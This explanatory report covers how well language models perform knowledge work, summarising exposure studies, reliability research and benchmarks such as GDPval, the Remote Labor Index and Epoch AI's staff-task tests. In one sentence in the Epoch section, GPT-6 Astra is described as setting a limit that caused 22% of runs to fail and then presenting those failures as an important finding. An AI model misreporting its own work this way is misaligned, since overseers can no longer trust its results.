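# Language models in knowledge work: what they can do, why their output misleads, and what this means for jobs

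## What does it mean for a language model to do knowledge work?

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is mainly information or judgement, such as a report, a program, a legal draft or a set of accounts. For decades the people who did it used computers as tools, as when an analyst decided which columns a spreadsheet should add up. Language models, the software behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can now produce the whole deliverable, the finished item that a client or manager receives. The client may not be able to rely on it, though, and much of the research on AI and jobs depends on the difference between producing a deliverable and producing a reliable one.

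Suppose a maker of coffee machines is thinking of selling in a new country and orders a ten-page market analysis. The report has a summary, charts, footnotes and a recommendation to go ahead. Nothing about page six looks odd, but it gives the market's yearly growth as 12%, while the table it cites has 2%. The recommendation is based on the wrong number.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that predicts text. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, by Frey and Osborne, estimates that a person would need a thousand lifetimes to read the training material for such a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions of the next word in a passage better match the actual text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to steer the model towards responses that people rate highly. To answer a question,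 the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text so far and repeats this until the answer is complete.

*Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) compares this to the autoregressive models economists use to forecast the next value in a series from earlier values. A language model working alone generates a figure that would be plausible in its place instead of looking one up, and 12% is as plausible a growth rate as 2%. Askitas concluded that language models excel at style but not at substance. Newer models get the substance right far more often than that conclusion suggests, but his account of the mechanism still explains how a well-written sentence can contain a false number.

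A chatbot is a language model with a text box. The model replies to what the user asks, and the user does anything further, such as opening a file or running a calculation. An agent takes over some of those steps. The term "agent" was long so loose that the programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions by asking people on Twitter. In May 2025 Willison (2025) reported one from a workshop at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: "models using tools in a loop". He later settled on nearly the same wording, adding that the loop serves a goal.

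In this loop, the model writes a request for a tool, perhaps a web search or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next request, and the process repeats until it delivers a final answer. For the coffee-machine company, an agent might search for trade statistics, download a table, calculate growth, draw the charts and write the ten pages. The client may look only at those pages. If the agent misread the table early on, every later step relied on the mistaken 12% figure.

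### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study technology and employment usually analyse tasks rather than whole jobs. A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, and a job is a bundle of tasks plus responsibility for how they fit together. This approach owes much to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which took a "machine's-eye" view of work and identified the tasks a computer could perform as routine ones, such as bookkeeping calculations, for which a programmer can write explicit rules. It called other tasks nonroutine, because people can do them without being able to state how.

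They put the idea into a small equation. Let R be the labour that goes into routine tasks, N the labour that goes into nonroutine tasks and C the amount of computing. Output is then

Q = (R + C)^(1−b) × N^b, with b between 0 and 1.

Routine labor (R) and computers (C) are added together, so a computer can replace a routine worker. Nonroutine labor (N) multiplies that sum, so cheaper computing makes nonroutine workers more productive. For example, a lawyer with a better database search does better research. The same technology can therefore replace one worker and raise the value of another, or replace some parts of a person's job and raise the value of other parts.

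American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the theory. Autor and colleagues found that routine work declined and nonroutine mental work grew, most of all in the industries that computerised fastest. Their model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same, so counting job titles would have missed that part.

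In 2003 the market analysis fell on the human side of their line, because very few programs could draw inferences or put together a persuasive argument. Language models crossed that line because they learn from examples and do not need anyone to write down the rules. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), therefore divides tasks into simple and complex instead, based on how much knowledge a task needs, how clear its goal is, how far its parts depend on one another and how much context it requires. More than 70% of the experiments it covers dealt with simple tasks, so forecasts about a profession based on such experiments need care.

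Technology also creates tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe a displacement effect, when machines take over work that people did, and a reinstatement effect, when new tasks arise in which people have the advantage. They attribute slow employment growth over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In the coffee-machine case, an agent might displace the junior analyst who copied out statistics and speed up the senior one who drafts the text. Someone would also have to check the agent's figures against their sources, a task that hardly existed before.

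The bundle of tasks that makes up a job can also change. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) points to recent theory in which AI splits jobs and regroups their tasks without fully automating any of them, because tasks depend on one another. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. A firm can give the middle three steps to AI as a chain and have a person check only the report at the end. In their model, that check costs the same however long the chain is, which makes long chains attractive, but each added step lowers the chance that the whole chain is correct. If three steps each succeed independently 95% of the time, all three succeed about 86% of the time. An error like the growth rate on page six can start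 in the second step and still be there in the fourth.

### Exposure, and what a high score means

To quantify the task-based view, researchers need a list of tasks, and most use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network. This free database, sponsored by the US Department of Labor, covers 923 occupations in detail, with more than 19,000 task statements, and is updated quarterly. Few other countries have anything comparable, so researchers elsewhere often match American task descriptions to their own occupations. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that a software developer in India may do rather different work from one in the United States. The database also leaves out the order in which people perform their tasks, so an analyst's entry would not show that a correct recommendation depends on first getting the growth rate right.

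Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used this list for what became a standard measure of exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's task list AI could perform or speed up. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Their test was whether a language model could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half at equal quality. Each task received one of three grades:

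- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone at least halves the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but a tool built on top of it could.

The researchers graded some of the tasks themselves. Annotators experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models graded others, and GPT-4, then the company's newest model, graded the full set separately. On the measure that counts an E2 task as half an E1 task, people and GPT-4 agreed about 66% of the time. By the same measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Newspapers and later papers repeated these two figures.

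Those figures depend heavily on guesses about software that did not yet exist. When the human graders considered the model alone, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed. Counting every tool that someone might build raised the share to as much as 49%. Barbers came out with reasonably high exposure, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the graders had little first-hand knowledge of most of the occupations. They also warned that most of their analysis would not hold if tasks are a poor description of how people really work.

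Their definition of equal quality required that the recipient "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". Graders presumably imagined sound work, but a document can meet this definition while containing an error the recipient doesn't notice, just as the coffee-machine company would not notice the one on page six.

Even a perfect score of this kind would not forecast adoption, and Eloundou and colleagues made no such forecast. The scores leave out wages, prices and installation costs, and adoption also depends on law and habit. In March 2026 Anthropic compared the scores with records of how people use Claude. It had not observed Claude authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies, a task with the highest possible rating. In computing and mathematical occupations, the scores implied that models could help with 94% of tasks, while Claude covered 33%, counting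 automated use in full and use that assists a person at half weight. Part of the gap must be work that people do with other companies' models. The scores still help show where use is possible, since the 2023 study had rated 97% of the tasks in the records as feasible.

Exposure also doesn't amount to job loss. The measure counts a tool that helps an analyst the same as one that replaces an analyst. If market analyses take half the time, a consultancy might employ fewer analysts, or it might cut its prices and sell more analyses, depending on how many more its clients want. Firms may also redesign the work so thoroughly that the old task list no longer applies. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, whose job disappeared even though nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. A count of automatable tasks would have missed that risk. Estimates of exposure can also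 change. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs were exposed to machine learning and robotics, and they placed journalists and software engineers among those at low risk. Ten years later they were reconsidering the boundaries of that estimate because of programs that write articles and code.

### Capability, reliability and apparent competence

Exposure scores are about capability, meaning whether a model can do a task at least sometimes. Reliability is how consistently it gets the substance right across the cases it will meet, including unusual ones. If an agent produces a sound market analysis nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. Computer scientists report both kinds of figure, and quoting the first to a client who needs the second is misleading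 even though the figure is accurate.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately. They borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering and looked for four properties in an agent:

- it gives the same result when someone runs it again
- it copes when the wording of a request or the format of the data changes
- its stated confidence matches its record
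- its failures do limited damage

They ran every task five times. They measured the consistency of outcomes by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate, and averaging the results. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, because in both cases the user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only a little. The models became better at judging their own chances of success, but agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another run. This evidence is narrow. It comes from one set of research-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, with a single agent design for each, and none of the tasks involved writing a ten-page report. How much unreliability matters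 depends on whether someone checks the agent's work before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

Apparent competence is the level of ability that an observer infers from a few good examples and from surface quality. Surface quality is whatever one can judge without checking the substance, such as grammar, layout, tone, confidence and whether all the expected parts are there. A manager who received one version of the coffee-machine report with 2% on page six and another with 12% would find them equally well written. Apparent competence depends on the observer as much as on the model. An observer can also underestimate a model, as when someone remembers a bad answer from an early chatbot and never tries a newer one.

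Recent evidence on language models and work is hard to reconcile. In blind comparisons of single deliverables, experts now often rate the model's work as highly as a professional's, yet agents given a whole project still fail more often than they succeed. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but found tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into those occupations. Models as good as the expert ratings suggest should complete more projects and should already have eliminated more jobs, yet employers would have little reason to hire fewer beginners if models were as poor as the failed projects suggest.

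## Which professional tasks do models now perform as well as people?

Language models come closest to professional standards on self-contained tasks, where the person assigning the task supplies the instructions and materials. The coffee-machine company's market analysis would qualify if the company attached the trade tables, listed its questions and asked for ten pages with charts. In the best-known test of such tasks, experts rate the top model's work as good as or better than a professional's about three-quarters of the time.

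### How GDPval works

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) for professional work. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025, *GDPval*) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, nurses, film editors and concierges.

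Professionals from these occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional made in response. In an example from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster for *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to handling reservations, using a list of steps and a document of screenshots. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. The full collection has 1,320 tasks, and human experts graded the models on 220 of them.

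The grading has four steps:

1. The model receives the request and the files and produces a deliverable, with no chance to ask questions.
2. An expert in the same occupation receives the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables.
3. The expert ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing, which takes more than an hour per comparison on average.
4. The researchers repeat this with three deliverables per model for each task and three experts for each deliverable, or nearly 2,000 comparisons per model.

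The win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons in which the expert rates the model's deliverable as at least as good as the professional's. People often treat 50% as equal performance, which slightly favors the model because it gets credit for every tie. If a share t of comparisons end in ties, two equally good competitors would each have a win-or-tie rate of (1 + t)/2, or 60% when a fifth of comparisons are ties.

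The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name. Professional quality is also partly a matter of opinion, and human experts agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons. (OpenAI also trained an automated grader to imitate them.)

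### Scores since 2024

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a win-or-tie rate of 13.7%, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In autumn 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6%. That December OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2, a figure repeated in DevContentOps' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2* (2025). The top model on the *GDPval* poster, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reached roughly 74%.

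That seems to be the latest published comparison with human professionals. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, leave out GDPval and list Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work on which the model scored 59.3%. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said in November that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher. Agents' Last Exam is a different test, so these lower scores don't show that models have got worse since they reached 74% on GDPval.

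The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses GDPval's tasks to compare models with each other. On its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1890 points and GPT-5.5 had 1769. The points follow the Elo system used in chess, where a lead of 121 points corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. Such a ranking can continue long after models have overtaken people, but it doesn't measure how either model would do against a human professional.

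Results differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. In the 2025 results, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and that their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

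GPT-5 also did worse with less guidance, because it struggled to work out the missing context. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Even the shortened tasks were easier in this respect than much office work, since GDPval excludes tasks that require conversations with other people, specialised company software or a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down.

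### Formatting, accuracy and the severity of failures

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in autumn 2025 and did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was more accurate in following instructions and calculating, and it lost mainly because of formatting errors. In the coffee-machine case, a user might have to choose between a better-looking report with an incorrect 12% on page six and a plainer one with the correct 2%.

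Experts have good reason to care about layout, since a client can't use a slide whose text runs off the edge. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then instructed it to turn every page into an image, inspect the images and fix any errors. The black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also told GPT-5 to check its work for correctness, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain. Still, a model's score can rise noticeably without the model learning anything new about accounting or law.

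When experts preferred the human deliverable, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Grok and Google's Gemini frequently failed to provide a promised file or ignored the reference data. Every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

To find out how bad the failures were, the researchers took GPT-5's losing deliverables and asked other experts in the same occupations to classify them:

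- About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.
- About 26% were bad, meaning unfit for use but not dangerous.
- A little under half were acceptable but subpar. A client could have used them, but the professional's version was better.
- In the remaining 23%, the new experts disagreed with the first verdict and thought that the model's version was better.

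In most of the comparisons it lost, GPT-5 therefore still produced usable work. But the comparisons did not account for the consequences of mistakes, and one wrong diagnosis can do more harm than many dull memos.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

GDPval studies a few hundred substantial tasks closely. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT aimed to cover as much of the economy as possible. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations of model answers to over 6,000 O*NET tasks. They first used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which kept 62.6% of the list. GPT-5 then turned the selected tasks into scenarios of about 150 words that included all the necessary facts. The 41 models tested, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in text of no more than 700 words.

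The evaluators had worked in the occupation for at least six months, a much lower requirement than GDPval's minimum of four years. They did not know that AI had written the answers. Each evaluator rated five answers to the same scenario from 1 to 9, according to how a hypothetical manager would view them. Scores from 1 to 3 meant that the answer was not useful, and scores from 4 to 6 meant that it was useful after edits. The top three scores all meant that a manager could use the answer as delivered:

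- 7, minimally sufficient: it meets the minimum requirements of the task.
- 8, average quality: it is as good as the work of an average worker.
- 9, superior quality: it is better than that.

Mertens and colleagues counted a score of 7 or more as a success. By that standard, the best models of mid-2024 succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by late 2025 the figure was above 70%. Across all 41 models, old and new, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least of average quality and 27% were superior. Success rates by occupational group ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the figure covers only the written parts of the job.

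These scores measure whether experienced workers think a manager would accept an answer. A worker who doesn't check a figure in a confident answer may give the answer a 7 even if the figure is wrong. GDPval's experts could compare a deliverable with its source files and spent far longer doing so. Their verdicts are therefore better evidence of whether the content is sound, although they cover fewer tasks.

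Mertens and colleagues also wanted to know whether AI overtakes people suddenly or gradually. They estimated how the chance of success, P, depends on T, the time in minutes that a person needs for the task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ T))

Here a sets the general level of success, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For all models together, a was 1.02 and b was −0.27, which gives a success rate of 68% on a ten-minute task, 62% on a 100-minute task and 55% on a 1,000-minute task, or about two working days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier found a much steeper decline on software and research tasks, with b at −1.08. At that slope, a model that succeeded on 68% of ten-minute tasks would succeed on 42% of 100-minute tasks and 20% of 1,000-minute tasks.

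The steep decline would produce "crashing waves". As models improved, they would quickly go from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding, and the people who do those tasks would get little warning. The flatter decline produces "rising tides", in which each improvement raises the success rate by a few percentage points on tasks of every length. The MIT data fit rising tides, since newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. A market analyst would see AI drafts become acceptable a little more often each year and would have time to adapt, but could not avoid the change by moving to longer written tasks.

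The two results may differ because the tasks do. Extra length gives a model more ways to fail at programming than at writing memos, because one serious bug makes a program fail its test, while a manager may accept a memo with a weak paragraph. The MIT scenarios also had to be short enough for a survey. Even a task that would take a person a week got an answer of at most 700 words, which is much less than a week's work would usually produce. Mertens and colleagues point out that this limit could have hurt the models most on long tasks, in which case their true performance would decline even less as tasks get longer, though most answers were well below the limit.

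If the trend continues, by 2030 the best models will produce at least minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the length of the task. For answers at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85% to 96%. These projections assume that the odds of success keep growing by the same proportion each year. For example, a rise from 60% to 70% increases the odds from 1.5:1 to 2.3:1. If the odds grow by that proportion every five quarters until the end of 2030, they reach about 15:1, or a 94% success rate.

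The projection therefore depends on progress continuing at the pace of 2024 and 2025. It also assumes that the relationship between success and task length stays the same, and that the curve remains accurate near 100%, where the researchers had few observations. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. The projection covers only tasks whose facts fit into the prompt. They don't predict that firms will hand the work over to models, which would also depend on cost and regulation.

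### Executive decisions, banking and law

Models do much worse when researchers choose tasks for their difficulty. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions about decisions they knew from their own careers in Europe, in finance, marketing, business and product management. A question might involve dismissing staff in Germany, where the employer has to consult the works council, which represents employees and is elected by them. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. A question counted as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and met at least 60% of the checklist.

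The strongest model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. Answers by human experts reached 92.4% on a sample of 33 questions. All the human figures come from this smaller sample, so the comparison is rough. Fable 5's answers scored 4.14 out of 5 for general quality, close to the human experts' 4.33, but they met only 61.9% of the points on a checklist of what each question's author considered essential, while the experts' answers met 94.9%.

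EuroExec's design exaggerates the human lead. Question writers had to keep revising each question or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the points, which took about 30 attempts on average. The resulting checklists may contain points that other competent managers would also miss. The question writers also wrote the human answers, so they presumably knew what the checklists required. The models also worked without web search or files. EuroExec is good evidence that models still fail on some executive questions, but it can't show how often an ordinary executive would do better.

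Specialist work in finance and law can be harder still. The research firm SemiAnalysis released a benchmark that covers 11 areas, including finance, law, chip design and biology, but leaves out industries such as government, real estate and insurance. In the first results, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published in *GDPx* in early November, the best model scored 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month. They think GDPval's occupations were badly chosen, because most of the money from AI will come from a few demanding fields. Their benchmark is a good way to follow progress in those fields, but it was built to challenge the best models, so low scores on it don't show how well those models do ordinary office work.

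Another way to make a test harder is to make the agent find its own materials. The company Mercor did this in APEX-Agents, with tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that require working across many files and several applications. The research institute Epoch AI went further and tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, but Epoch would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision.

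The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The institute now partly automates that step. Newer models still fall short on the other tasks. Neither model tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met Epoch's standard for employees.

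Individual successes can still be impressive. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to reconstruct the poet W. H. Auden's famously difficult 1941 literature course. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) estimated that the result would have taken people months to produce, and he found no major errors when he checked it. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify this problem until he complained. Mollick believes that the remaining weaknesses of such models lie more in taste and judgement than in simple errors. His examples support that view, but he chose them himself, and GPT-6 Astra's misreading of an experiment at Epoch was a failure of substance.

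### Which tasks have the strongest evidence?

The table starts with the tasks for which there is the best evidence that models match people.

| Type of task | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, spreadsheets and slides with full instructions and files | The 2026 *GDPval* poster: about 74% wins or ties for the top model | Strong for average quality, because experts compared the work with a professional's; weaker for long tasks |
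| Short written tasks with all the facts supplied | Mertens and colleagues: above 70% minimally sufficient in late 2025 | Strong that workers would accept the text; weaker that the text is correct |
| Basic charts | Hong and colleagues: usually acceptable on the first try | Limited, because it comes from one organisation |
| Legal writing | Mertens and colleagues: 49.8% minimally sufficient across old and new models | Mixed, with only 600 ratings and no models from 2026 |
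| Executive decisions | Arnal and colleagues: 56.9% solved, against 92.4% for experts on a smaller sample | Fairly good that models miss important points; weak on the size of the human lead |
| Open-ended research and design | Hong and colleagues: 65% of requirements met | Fairly good that models need supervision, though from one organisation |

### What does a win-or-tie rate of 75% imply about errors?

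A win-or-tie rate of 75% means that experts prefer the professional's deliverable in a quarter of comparisons. The model wins more often than it loses if fewer than half of all comparisons are ties. A manager who could judge only by these comparisons would have good reason to choose the model.

Many of the model's deliverables lose only because the professional's version is better, so fewer than a quarter are faulty. If the losses were as severe as GPT-5's, 29% of them would be bad or catastrophic. That is about 7% of all deliverables, with catastrophic failures alone making up a little under 1% of all deliverables. These figures are only an illustration, because newer models may have a different mix of failures.

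The true share of faulty work could also be higher than 7%, because a deliverable can win and still contain a serious error. The coffee-machine report might beat a professional's version that lacks a clear recommendation, even though its growth rate is wrong, especially if the grader never opens the trade table. Let w be the share of winning or tied deliverables with a serious fault. The total share of faulty deliverables is then

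0.25 × 0.29 + 0.75 × w

If none of the winning or tied deliverables has a serious fault, the total is about 7%. If one in ten does, it is about 15%. GDPval doesn't measure this share or how often the professionals' own deliverables contain serious faults, so we can't tell from a win-or-tie rate whether models or professionals make fewer errors.

The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread across tasks. A model with a 75% average might match professionals every time on three quarters of tasks and never on the rest, or it might have a 75% chance of matching them on every task. In the first case, a firm could learn which tasks to keep for people. In the second, the same request could produce a sound market analysis one day and a poor one the next, so someone would have to check both.

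## How do models fare when given a whole project?

The best AI agent succeeded on 41.3% of whole freelance projects in November 2026, up from 2.5% for the best agent thirteen months earlier. People graded the agents on whether a client would accept the work, whereas GDPval's experts decide which of two deliverables is better.

### The Remote Labor Index

Both figures come from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built mainly from work that people had already done for pay. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After sifting through 550 candidates and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video animation, game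 development and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours.

Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's deliverable. In one, a client wants to see their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of its emerald-cut one, and asks for a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. The agent receives the brief, the files and a list of file formats the graders can open, then works alone.

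Human graders open both the agent's deliverable and the professional's. They give the agent's a 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a deliverable could meet every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

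Three people grade each deliverable and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between graders, but even two graders who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree on about 95% of them, because both would fail nearly everything.

The projects take about as long as randomly sampled Upwork jobs, but they don't represent all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to the client, jobs whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and back-end programming, which graders can't easily inspect in a browser. Leaving out client conversations probably makes the test easier for agents, while leaving out back-end programming probably makes it harder, since agents are good at code. Outsiders can examine only ten of the projects, because the researchers keep the other 230 private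 so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* and gave it the verdict "Not enough info".

### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed the equivalent of six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. The best score was still only 4.2% before July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale's leaderboard also lists 15.8% for Fable 5, while Human Progress' repost of the update lists 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

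The largest jump came in November, with the release announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at 41.3%, or about 99 projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Better models explain only part of the rise since 2025, because the agents also got larger budgets and better tools. In the first round, an agent could spend at most $30 on a project and worked through either a command line or a simulated mouse and keyboard. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Agents now had up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs for drawing, 3D modelling, video and sound.

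The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent to act as a demanding client, because the agents doing the work tended to rate it too highly. The second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out.

No model on the leaderboard is listed with both the old and the new equipment, so the scores can't show how much the equipment contributed. But in July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same tools and their equipment differed mainly in budget, yet Fable 5 did almost twice as well. Most of the later rise therefore probably came from the models.

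### Why the early projects failed

Scale Labs sorted the failures of the first agents into four overlapping groups:

- 45.6% were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings or amateurish 3D models.
- 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early.
- 17.6% had technical faults, such as empty or corrupt files.
- 14.8% were inconsistent, as when a house changed its design from one view to the next.

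A client would notice most of these faults within a minute, unlike the wrong growth rate in the coffee-machine report, which looks no different from a correct one. The agents' few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and finding data.

By July the failures had become harder to spot. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept the ring as finished work. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not come from its 3D model.

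### Longer projects were not harder

A common way to summarise an agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizons METR measures on software tasks have grown quickly, and people often use them to predict when AI will be able to do a week's or a month's work. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

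On the Remote Labor Index they were not. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken and found that the three models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The equation that Mertens and colleagues used for written tasks shows why this is a problem for time horizons. To find the length T at which the chance of success is one half, one solves a + b × log₁₀ T = 0, which gives

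log₁₀ T = −a/b

If success doesn't depend on length, b is zero and the equation has no solution. If b is slightly positive, the solution is the length above which the model succeeds more than half the time, so it can't be a limit on what the model can do.

Human working time is a poor measure of how hard these projects are for agents because the projects are so varied. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or test a fast video game, but these tasks were still beyond the agents. Yet the agents could finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. Among programming tasks, a longer one usually contains more of the same kind of work, so longer tasks tend to be harder. In this more varied set, a two-day project may differ from a two-hour one mostly in the type of work, such as architecture instead of music.

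These results rest on few successes, about 38 for Fable 5 and 15 for GPT-5.5, so a gentle decline in success on longer work could have gone unnoticed. In METR's results, the odds of success fall by about two thirds each time the work gets ten times longer, and a decline that steep would have been hard to miss, at least for Fable 5. Time horizons may still be useful within software, but METR's chart doesn't show when an agent could take over a week of mixed office work.

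### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI's experiments began with one researcher's job. In February 2026 Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from his own work, which he described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026):

- The first was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with over forty parameters. The agent's page worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's.
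- The second was to write an article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, there were still so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.
- The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site and Epoch's own website, which takes Ho about two hours. One agent copied the main text to the newsletter site but made up the footnotes.

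Ho found writing the article easier than building the web page, but he expected AI to take longer to learn to write the article. He gave AI even odds of succeeding at the web page by late 2027 and at the article by late 2028 or early 2029.

A larger version followed in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt, and no human help. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with clearly defined tasks. The leading models met 65% of the requirements but produced nothing that Epoch would have accepted unchanged.

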